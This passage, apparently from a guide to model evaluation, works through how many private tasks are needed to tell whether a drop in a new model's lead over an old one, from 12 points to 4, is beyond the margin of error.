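It is also important to decide in advance how large a drop in the new model's lead would matter. Suppose the new model leads the old one by 12 points on a set of private tasks, and by only 4 points on a new set three months later, with the two models giving different results on 28% of the tasks each time. With 200 tasks in each set, the margin of error on that 8-point drop is about 10 points, so the lead may not have shrunk at all. With 500 tasks in each, the margin is about 6.5 points, and the same drop would count against the claim.
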